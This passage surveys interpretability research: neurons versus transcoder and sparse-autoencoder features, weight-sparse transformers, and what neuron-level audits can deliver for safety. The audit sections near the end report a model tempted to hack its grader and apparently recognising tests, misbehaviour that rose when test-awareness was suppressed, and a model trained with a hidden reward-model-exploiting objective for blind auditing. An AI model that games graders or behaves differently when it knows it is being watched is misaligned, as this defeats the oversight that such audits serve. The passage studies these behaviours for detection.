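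The example shows that single neurons can correspond to recognisable steps in a computation. It is weaker evidence that someone could discover an unknown computation this way, because the researchers already knew from the earlier study which six groups to look for, and they left the other 234 neurons out of their explanation. Some neuron descriptions would also have been poor clues on their own, since few people would guess that a neuron for Houston helps the model process Dallas.

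### Transcoder features that are really neurons

If neurons and learned features produce similar circuits, they may be partly the same units, but Ye and colleagues seemed to find little overlap. In Gemma-2-2B, 66% of transcoder features had decoder vectors unlike any neuron's output vector, and only 3.2% closely matched one. But they looked only for vectors pointing the same way, so they would have counted a feature as unlike a neuron if its decoder vector pointed in the opposite direction to the neuron's output vector.

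Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of the same neuron. They measure the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, and require at least 0.6 or 0.7. The table gives the results for one family of transcoders on Gemma 3. The first two percentage columns are for a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last is an average over the later half of the layers, with a threshold of 0.7.

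| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Share of activations, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but are active more than ten times as often as the others. At two-thirds depth they account for most of a transcoder's feature activity, and their share rises steadily with model size. The rise disappears in the last column, so the 82.8% figure depends as much on the chosen layer and threshold as on model size. Across the 13 transcoders in the study, the average share in the later half of the layers ranges from 14% for Qwen 3 1.7B to 59% for a denser Gemma transcoder. The share is usually lower in the early layers.

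Neuron features were also mostly responsible for two behaviours that other researchers had already traced. In Llama 3.1 8B, a group including Feucht had found 28 neurons in one layer that help the model add numbers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features matching these neurons, and ablating the features' contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Of eight features in Gemma 3 4B that track the position within a line of text, seven followed a single neuron. Researchers could therefore have learned some of what they know from transcoders by studying the neurons instead.

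### Reconstruction and behaviour

A transcoder can imitate an MLP's output closely and still be a poor substitute for it. Suppose the correct output is (10, 1) and only the second number affects the next-word prediction. The approximation (10, 0) has a squared error of 1 but loses the number that affects the prediction, while (0, 1) has a squared error of 100 and leaves the prediction unchanged. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore measured both the approximation's error and how much the model's next-token probabilities changed when the approximation replaced the MLP.

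Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons at each token, typically 32 to 128. Without adjustment, these neurons reproduced both the model's predictions and the MLP's output poorly. They then trained one matrix per layer to correct the combined output of the neurons they kept. After this correction, the neurons matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although their error in the MLP's output was still much larger. The pattern held across several models, and the researchers conclude that part of what transcoders learn does not affect the model's behaviour.

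The comparison is somewhat unfair to transcoders. The researchers trained the extra matrix partly to match the model's predictions, which is one of the two things they measured, and they report no such correction for the transcoders. A transcoder with the same correction might do as well. Still, the result shows that a few dozen neurons per layer contain most of the information needed for the model's predictions.

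Shabalin and Piotrowski avoid this problem with another test, which compares how small changes to the input affect the output of the real MLP and of the transcoder. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, while all its other features together scored about 0.05. In the later layers, the strongest neurons, with no correction, did at least as well as the full transcoder. An explanation that matches the output on ordinary text but responds differently to small changes is probably not faithful to the computation the model performs.

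### Different training runs, different features

If SAEs find a model's true features, training one twice should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a partner feature in the other SAE. The paired SAEs shared 42% of their features on the small model Pythia 160M, but only 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was larger.

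The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features had accurate descriptions, so a single SAE can miss features that people would find meaningful. A list of features from one SAE is therefore a poor basis for enumerative safety. Overlap was higher for SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, and it fell as dictionaries grew.

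The unshared features may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though their test was easier to pass because it compared only decoder vectors. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones often activated on word fragments or punctuation. Removing them did little damage to the model's predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable features did much more.

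Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs span much the same region of activation space. Two people can describe the same flat surface with different pairs of axes, and SAEs from different runs may differ in a similar way. But each region has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so the regions would overlap a good deal by chance. The researchers' remedy for the instability is more convincing: they pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and built an SAE that was much more stable and reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard one.

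Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many of the transcoder features that recur across runs are neuron features. In a TopK transcoder with about 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that little else in a transcoder is reliable, but the results from their JumpReLU transcoders are evidence against this. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred, and only 13,000 of those matched a neuron. The paper does not explain the more than 50,000 features that recurred without matching one.

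Neurons pass this test automatically because they are fixed parts of the model. A harder test is whether similar units would appear if someone trained another model. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched individual coordinates between language models by how they responded to 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 when the researchers rotated one model's coordinates at random. The difference was small but appeared in every pair of models. The researchers studied the hidden states that pass between layers, where there is less reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful than there is for MLP neurons. The best possible rotation did better than the model's own coordinates, so learned directions could improve on them.

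### What transcoders find that neurons miss

Neurons fall short of learned features most clearly at moderate activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked which unit a further passage activates. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when all the passages came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse with neurons when the passages came from the whole range. The top examples make neurons look easier to interpret than they are, as they did for BERT.

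This may also explain what a neuron feature adds to its neuron. The feature is typically active only about a third as often as its neuron, so it could be isolating one meaning from a mixture. In one case, Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". No neuron in the layer stood for red, but three polysemantic neurons were active. The transcoder combined small groups of neurons into features that responded specifically to red.

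Neurons and transcoder features differ most in how well they detect common two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of these phrases, such as "social security", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, and the transcoder features did better. For each phrase, they took the neuron and the transcoder feature that detected it best and looked at the passage that activated each one most. That passage contained the phrase 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and never for neurons. On 113 other detection tasks in the same model, the best single neuron beat the best transcoder feature on 70 and lost on 18.

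The neurons still had the information, since a classifier that used eight of them could detect the phrases with a score of at least 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The phrases seem to be represented across several neurons, as superposition predicts. A transcoder can gather them into single features, but not every transcoder does this well. On Qwen 3 4B, the match rate was 21.7% for one training method and 2.6% for another.

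Learned features can also have clear effects on a model's output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) selected SAE features whose decoder vectors favour a coherent set of words, such as "ice", "freezer" and "cold". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models qualified. Ablating such a feature in Gemma-2-9B or Llama-3.1-8B typically changed the score of its main word by between 0.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the layer. Ablating a comparison feature that was active at the same position typically changed it by at most 0.13. The difference is partly due to how they chose the features, and they did not test neurons in the same way, but the result shows that some learned features help predict what an intervention will do.

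### Choosing a unit

In the later half of the layers of a dense model (one without separate experts), neurons are a better starting point than learned features for finding the parts that cause a behaviour. They need no extra training, their circuits are as small as SAE circuits, and many of the active transcoder features in those layers are neurons anyway. The evidence supports counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and concentrating on strong activations, but not treating its top examples as its full meaning.

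Transcoders are more useful in early layers, for narrow concepts such as phrases, and for separating the meanings mixed together in one neuron. They can also give a more complete diagram. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, with 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma transcoders left less of the signal unexplained than neurons did, but their own TopK transcoders did not. Anyone who relies on a transcoder feature should check that it reappears in another training run and that changing it has the expected effect.

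There is less of a choice outside the MLPs, where researchers who want sparse units have to learn them.

There is less evidence for other kinds of model. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may have let models hold more features while keeping activations sparse. If so, results from Llama and Gemma may not apply to older models such as GPT-2 XL, whose neuron labels did badly in patching tests. The case for neurons may be stronger in models with many experts, because they have so many neurons. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in the experts matched 20.1% of the phrases, while neurons in a dense Gemma matched none.

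Transcoders for such models also require a lot of compute because they have to be so large. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend at least four transcoder features for every neuron. Each layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 92,224 neurons, so a transcoder would need about 370,000 features per layer. They advise against using transcoders on models of this kind. Most of the largest open models have this design, but the study tested only two such models, and less thoroughly than dense models.

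## Language models trained to have readable neurons

Developers usually choose a model's architecture and training for performance, and interpretability researchers then study the resulting model. A few groups have instead changed the architecture or the training to make neurons easier to interpret. If this worked without drawbacks, developers could build models whose neurons each had one meaning, and researchers would not need to separate out each neuron's meanings afterwards.

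### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage superposition by making the neurons in a layer compete. They replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of the neurons' inputs, and × multiplies entry by entry. Softmax turns x into positive fractions that sum to 1, with the largest entries getting most of the total. A concept that uses one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and keeps nearly all its strength. A concept spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and loses three quarters of its strength.

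The neurons seemed much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size, restored normal performance in models with up to about 50 billion parameters. But the rescaling also makes small activations large again, so later layers can still use a concept that the activation function has suppressed. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the new design may make some features readable while hiding others in small activations.

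Members of the team compared the neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two on each and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35% in the ordinary versions. In the 64-layer model the share was 42%, compared with 33% in the ordinary version. The team later became more pessimistic about this measure because it covers only strong activations and would completely miss features hidden in small ones.

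### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections between neurons. In an ordinary dense model, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual stream. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Training starts with a dense model. After each update, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps falls gradually over roughly the first half of training until it reaches the target. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The design also allows only about one in four activations to be nonzero at each step.

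A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in representing many concepts. Sparse weights also make the residual stream's individual entries, or channels, plausible units to interpret. The residual stream has no privileged basis in a dense model, but rotating its coordinates in a sparse model would turn most of the zero weights into nonzero ones.

The models learned from Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, and used pruning to find a small circuit for each:

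1. They attached an on-off switch to every node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel.
2. Switching a node off fixed its activation at its average over the training text.
3. An optimiser adjusted the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on.
4. They kept the smallest circuit whose loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

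They measured a circuit's size by its edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

### How one model closes a string

A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer detect the opening quotation mark, and the layer writes two signals to the residual stream. The first is positive for either kind of mark, while the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies values from the tokens that match best. A later head uses the first signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark, and the second as its value, so it copies the type of mark.

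Suppose the signals are (1, 1) at a double quotation mark, (1, −1) at a single quotation mark and (0, 0) everywhere else. If a string opens with a single quotation mark, the head attends to the token whose first signal is 1 and copies its second signal, −1. The model then closes the string with a single quotation mark.

Keeping only the circuit preserved the model's performance on the task, and removing the circuit severely damaged it. But the two neurons and two attention channels at the circuit's centre have 41 edges, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The explanation does not cover what the other 32 do in other contexts. Gao and colleagues also found that some of the circuit's nodes, but not all, have exactly one meaning across the training distribution.

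They worked through two other circuits by hand, choosing all three for their apparent simplicity and spending about a day on each.

| Task | Main parts | Edges connecting them to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 |
| Tracking whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6, plus 59 left out of the short explanation | 283, plus 1,217 |

They are optimistic that someone could understand the string-closing circuit without knowing the task in advance, but expect this to be hard for the other two circuits.

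The bracket circuit provides the best evidence that such explanations can be useful. The model must close a list with either one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and another checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one.

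Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, and the full model failed on long nested lists. They also made it fail by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list. They report that long lists also cause errors in dense models of similar ability. Explaining the mechanism revealed failures that the original tests had missed, though it did not rule out others.

### What readability costs

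On average across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller but the model worse at prediction. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the model better at prediction, partly because each neuron then had fewer connections.

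This suggests building very wide, very sparse models, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to scale them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping circuits readable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, because current chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. The researchers expect to reduce the extra compute, but argue that even on chips designed for them, sparse models could not be as efficient as dense ones, because routing each weight separately takes extra space on the chip.

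Setting weights to zero doesn't by itself produce small circuits. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), removing the smallest 70% of weights from an image model after ordinary training made its circuits larger, raising the share of the model's nodes in a typical circuit by 3.75 percentage points. The smaller circuits in the language models therefore probably come from training under the sparsity constraint.

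### Readable but unfaithful circuits

Drori repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories (*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, February 2026). The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third, and the circuits looked interpretable. But Drori also presented four lines of evidence that pruning can produce circuits that do not show how the full model works.

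One task was nonsense. Given "when rita went to the woods," the circuit had to continue with "when", and if the name was male, it had to continue with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes. It is some reassurance that the nonsense task took more nodes, but there was no reason for the model to have learned the nonsense rule.

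Pruning could also remove an important step. In the full model, an attention head focused on the name to choose the pronoun, but in the pruned circuit the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the only values it kept were strongly active on names and nearly zero elsewhere.

Some nodes had a different meaning in the pruned circuit than in the full model. One had positive activations on male names in the full model but negative activations on female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Labelling such a node from its behaviour in the circuit would misdescribe what it does in the full model.

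The last line of evidence matters most for guarantees. Drori used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. In every prompt used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so two rules fitted equally well:

- use the gender of the first name;
- use the opposite of the second name's gender.

The rules disagree when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right answer 81% of the time in those cases, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those runs followed the second rule and almost always failed when the genders matched. They met the criterion used to select them but didn't correctly predict the model's behavior on slightly different inputs.

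Pruning can fail in this way because it searches for any set of nodes that performs the task. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than 10⁸⁷ possible sets of 30, and some may do things that the full model never does. For example, if two nodes cancel each other out, as in the toy models of superposition, switching off only one has an effect that never appears in the full model. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who had seen similar problems in other work suggested that a circuit should pass only if it still works when an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to switch back on. The commenter also suspected that recent work on neurons has the same problem, but had not checked.

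Drori's results may overstate the problem for the original circuits, because he switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of their average. He used zero to get smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though with them a circuit needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. He also says that his results show a flaw in the pruning method and provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising.

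A commenter who compared the results with "our experiments", and so seems to be from the original team, called the work "really cool" and the evidence of changed roles "very crisp". The commenter was surprised that setting nodes to zero gave smaller circuits, because they had generally found the opposite. Gao and colleagues had already conceded part of the point in the original paper, where they wrote that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with one from other text.

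In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested sparse training without pruning. They asked whether a short rule could identify when a single weight matters. A language model wrote candidate rules, such as "the token is *import* or *from*", and the researchers then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If removing the weight everywhere raises the model's loss by 0.0010, and keeping it only where the rule applies raises the loss by just 0.0002, the rule accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75% of the effect, restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover at most 25%, and the result had to hold on new text.

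By this standard, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights were interpretable in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. This is good evidence that sparse training makes a model's parts more readable. Even in the sparse models, most of the sampled weights failed, possibly because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens. A rule that passes also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

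Sparsity does not remove backups either. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found a 20-neuron circuit for each of 16 prompts in another small model. Most of the circuits reproduced the model's prediction, but for some prompts, removing the circuit left much of the predicted word's probability intact.

### Two routes to large models

Gao and colleagues say it will be infeasible to use their method to train interpretable frontier models from scratch or to fully interpret existing ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post on the project, Gao calls the need for special pretraining a downside that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

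The first alternative is to study a readable model of moderate size. In an AI Alignment Forum post about the paper, leogao (2025) described this as the main way the work might have an impact. He thinks that fully understanding a GPT-3-level model could greatly help in developing a general theory of cognition.

Findings from such a model would apply to frontier models only if both kinds of model use similar circuits. The paper reports that the same tokens tend to be hard for sparse and dense models to predict, with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.94 between two dense models. This is weak evidence of similar circuits, because two models can have difficulty with the same tokens while using different methods to predict them. The shared failure on long lists is stronger evidence because it follows from a particular mechanism.

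The size of the circuits is a further problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to leogao, pointed out that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The researchers also expect explanations of complex behaviour to be extremely large, and think people may need automated tools to understand them.

The second route is to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. The researchers trained small networks called bridges, which translate between the two models' activations before each attention block and MLP. Training rewarded accurate translation, as well as correct predictions when a calculation began in one model and finished in the other.

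To test the bridge between the sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated this change through the bridge, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a smaller effect. Both models had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

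These tests show that the models match on a few signals. But bridges resemble sparse autoencoders and, like them, have an unknown worst-case error, so even a proof about the sparse model would not apply to the dense one.

The researchers suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as cases of deception or refusal. That would take much less compute, and they think it could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. But developers would first have to collect examples of the behaviour, and the sparse model might not match the dense one on kinds of deception missing from the examples.

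## What neuron-level work delivers for the safety of large models

Safety teams mostly work with models that nobody trained to be readable. Qwen3-32B, the model in Cammarata's preliminary audit, has 1,638,400 neurons to inspect, or 3,276,800 poles. The usual way to count neurons, as in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), is to multiply the number of layers by the width of each MLP. Partimus' *Qwen3-32B* lists 64 layers, and a Qwen3 configuration file on Hugging Face gives a width of 25,600.

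### What a survey could miss

Cammarata estimates that 2–4% of the model's poles, or 66,000 to 131,000, are not yet understood. Suppose a harmful mechanism used 28 poles, the same as the number of neurons that help Llama 3.1 8B add numbers. If those poles were a random draw from the whole model, the chance that at least one was unexplained would be between 43% and 68%. But most of them would almost certainly have descriptions, so an auditor would have a reasonable chance of noticing something.

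A harmful mechanism may not involve typical neurons, though. A neuron that responds only to a rare trigger provides few examples to describe, so it is more likely than most to go unexplained. Cammarata, quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, says that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. Such neurons may also be harder to observe activating. A neuron that activates on one token in 100 million has only an 18% chance of activating at all in 20 million tokens, the amount of text GLUScope draws on.

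An auditor could instead examine a random sample. The 3/n rule for tests without a failure also applies here. If a sample of 500 neurons from Qwen3-32B contained no harmful ones, up to 0.6% of the model's neurons, or about 9,800, could still be harmful at 95% confidence. This assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful neuron sampled. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to about 19,600.

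A clean sample of 500 neurons is therefore good evidence against a model full of recognisably harmful neurons, but almost no evidence against a mechanism of 28 neurons, because it would miss all 28 more than 99% of the time. The auditor would need to examine about 166,000 neurons, a tenth of the model, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and 95% of the model to have the same chance of including a particular one.

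None of this addresses Nanda's objection that harm can arise from combinations of neurons. Qwen3-32B has about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons. Researchers could use the weights to discard pairs whose neurons have little influence on each other, but many pairs would still remain. Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 connections to explain most of one grammatical behaviour in a smaller model.

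Examining every pole instead produces false alarms. If a labelling model wrongly marks one pole in 1,000 as suspicious, it will mark about 3,300 harmless poles in Qwen3-32B. Even if it also finds all 28 harmful ones, fewer than 1% of its warnings will be correct. Many of the false alarms will have accurate labels. A neuron for deception might activate when the model reads a detective story, summarises a fraud trial or warns a user about a scam, and the model needs to represent deception to do these tasks well.

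### The cost of labels and tests

Labelling itself is probably affordable. The table assumes that it costs one cent per pole for a language model to read a few thousand tokens of examples and write a short description. It shows the resulting costs for Qwen3-32B and for five models whose dimensions are listed in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*.

| Model | Layers × width | Neurons | Poles | Cost of labels |
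|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 40 × 32,768 | 1.31 million | 2.62 million | $26,000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 × 25,600 | 1.64 million | 3.28 million | $33,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 × 27,648 | 1.77 million | 3.54 million | $35,000 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 × 28,672 | 2.29 million | 4.59 million | $46,000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 × 29,568 | 2.37 million | 4.73 million | $47,000 |
| Mistral-Large (123B) | 88 × 28,672 | 2.52 million | 5.05 million | $50,000 |

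The cost grows more slowly than model size. Mistral-Large has about five times as many parameters as Mistral-Small but fewer than twice as many neurons, partly because each of its neurons has more weights. At ten cents per pole, every figure would be ten times higher but still small compared with the cost of training a large model.

Checking the labels is much more expensive. A person who spent one minute on each pole of Qwen3-32B would need about 55,000 hours, or 27 years of full-time work. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes a research agent that costs $1,000 a month for five to ten experiments a week, or roughly $23–46 per experiment. At that price, running one experiment for each unexplained pole of Qwen3-32B would cost between $1.5 million and $6 million, and running one for every pole would cost $75–150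 million. These figures are crude because one experiment could test many neurons and a difficult neuron could need several experiments. But they suggest that a developer could afford to label every pole and test some of them, and would need to choose carefully which ones to test.

Testing every pair would cost about $13 billion, even at one cent each. The Hindustan Times considers it too early to tell whether Cammarata's approach will scale to frontier models. On these numbers, the price of labels is unlikely to prevent it from scaling.

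### Audits before release

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, reporting the model's capabilities and safety test results. Some recent cards include work on the model's internal activity, much of it about evaluation awareness, which is whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

Astral Codex Ten describes the version in the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic placed the model in situations that tempted it to cheat, for instance by hacking the system that graded its work. The model did suspiciously well. To detect the concept of being in a test, Anthropic then built a linear probe, which measures how far the model's activations point in a chosen direction. The probe indicated that the model recognised the test between 8% and 17% of the time. Anthropic also suppressed the concept to see how the model behaved without it.

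The percentages help put a limit on how misleading the tests could be. If the model recognises a test 17% of the time and never cheats when it does, the rate of cheating among unrecognised tests is 1/0.83, or about 1.2, times the measured rate. That correction is small, but it assumes that the probe catches every case of recognition and that the model is equally likely to recognise a test whether or not it would otherwise have cheated. If the most tempting situations are also the most obviously artificial, the correction could be much larger.

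Suppression avoids the second assumption because it shows what the model does in the same situations with the concept reduced. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed SAE features and similar directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Ordinary testing would therefore have made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. If suppression had changed nothing, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the model might behave well regardless, or it might represent the same concept in a direction the researchers did not suppress.

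In both cases the unit was a direction across many neurons. The audits required a way to measure one concept that the researchers had already thought of, not a description of any single neuron.

### Looking for a planted objective

When an audit of a model finds nothing, it is hard to tell whether the audit missed a problem or there was none. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this difficulty by giving a model a hidden objective and asking other researchers to investigate the model.

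The researchers first trained the model on documents describing flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It also began to exploit flaws that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models rather than a set of separate exploits.

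Four teams looked for concerning behaviour and its causes in a model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the model's objective. They used SAE features, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

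This is the best evidence that researchers with access to a model's internals can uncover an objective nobody has told them about, but it is weaker evidence for any particular tool. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so comparing the teams cannot show how much interpretability helped and how much reading the documents that caused the problem did. Where interpretability did contribute, it used learned features rather than individual neurons.

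The sample is also small. If each team with full access succeeds with probability q, the chance that all three succeed is q³, which is still 5% when q is 37%, so the result is compatible with a method that fails more often than it works. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident, because it comes from a distinctive set of documents. But the design is good, and repeating it with different objectives would show how often auditors miss something. A developer would need to know that rate before relying on an audit that found nothing.

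### A fault traced to one neuron

Balsam gives an example in which the unit was a neuron. It comes from WeirdChat, a collection by the research organisation Transluce of questions that reliably get strange answers from language models. Models consistently answer yes when someone who has had four drinks at a party where everyone else has had eight asks whether they should drive, as the most sober person there.

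A researcher at Goodfire used attribution to look for the cause of the wrong answer and found a single neuron whose activation rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Increasing the neuron's activation corrected the answer. According to Cognitive Revolution, this did not affect unrelated behaviour.

Suppose the neuron adds 0.3 to the score of "no" for each drink, and the model answers "no" when the total reaches 1.8. Four drinks contribute only 1.2, so the model answers "yes." Doubling the neuron's effect raises the contribution to 2.4 and corrects the answer. Multiplying the effect by seven would too, but the model would then answer "no" to driving after a single drink. The neuron's description isn't enough to determine the size of the correction.

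This case has the features that make neuron-level work practical. The fault was known and easy to reproduce, the researcher could rank neurons by their contribution to one answer, and changing the neuron immediately tested the diagnosis. The researcher didn't have to understand the rest of the model. But this is a single example from an interview, without figures for how many other questions the researcher tried. The company also sells interpretability tools, so it has an obvious reason to mention its successes. In other cases the cause may be spread over hundreds of neurons, as it was for subject-verb agreement.

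Balsam himself calls steering a kind of cheating. It proves that a mechanism matters by forcing the model into a state it would not otherwise have reached, and there is no general method for turning that into a repair. He compares a model to an old codebase in which some modules communicate when they shouldn't and others fail to communicate when they should. Interpretability researchers have become fairly good at reading the code, but reorganising it is harder. He would like a training process that produces the right activation in the first place.

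Goodfire's predictive data debugging is one step in that direction. Balsam thinks that most of a model's knowledge comes from its initial training, and that later training mainly makes some existing behaviours more likely. If so, the concepts active while a model reads training data should help predict what that data will reinforce. Researchers can run a dataset through the model before training on it, look for concepts they never meant to affect, and find the examples responsible. They can then remove those examples or change the reward. Goodfire found that the two remedies had similar benefits and side effects. Balsam says the company has since repeated the work on models as large as Kimi K3.

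He thinks MLPs are already sparse and fairly easy to interpret, but that the residual stream and the attention blocks need tools other than neuron-level analysis. For the residual stream, he favours a relative of the SAE that gives each feature several dimensions, so that a single feature can represent, for example, the days of the week as points on a circle. For attention, he favours methods that divide up the weights. Goodfire has used weight-based methods, followed by further training, to make a language model forget German while keeping its Dutch.

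### When a simple probe does better

A probe checks whether a model's activations point in the direction associated with a concept. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a model that has three neurons. Researchers average its activations over text about cats in many contexts, which gives (0.8, 0, 0.35). New activations of (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with that average, so the model is probably representing a cat. For (0.1, 0.9, 0), the similarity is 0.10. In practice, researchers usually learn the direction from labelled examples, by choosing the weights that best separate texts with the property from texts without it.

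Any detector that uses a single neuron is a linear probe with a nonzero weight on only that neuron. The best probe over a whole layer must therefore fit at least as well as the best neuron in it, given the same examples and the same measure of error. The probe could still do worse on new kinds of text if its extra weights fit patterns peculiar to those examples.

Many researchers expected classifiers built from learned features to do better on new kinds of input, because a feature that corresponds to a real concept should carry over to new situations. In 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tested this by training classifiers to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts. The team then tried them on kinds of prompt that were missing from the training set, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect even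 on the new kinds, while classifiers built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did worse. The SAE may fail to capture part of the signal, or it may split the signal among features for particular kinds of harm, so that a classifier trained on weapons and fraud gives no weight to the feature for blackmail.

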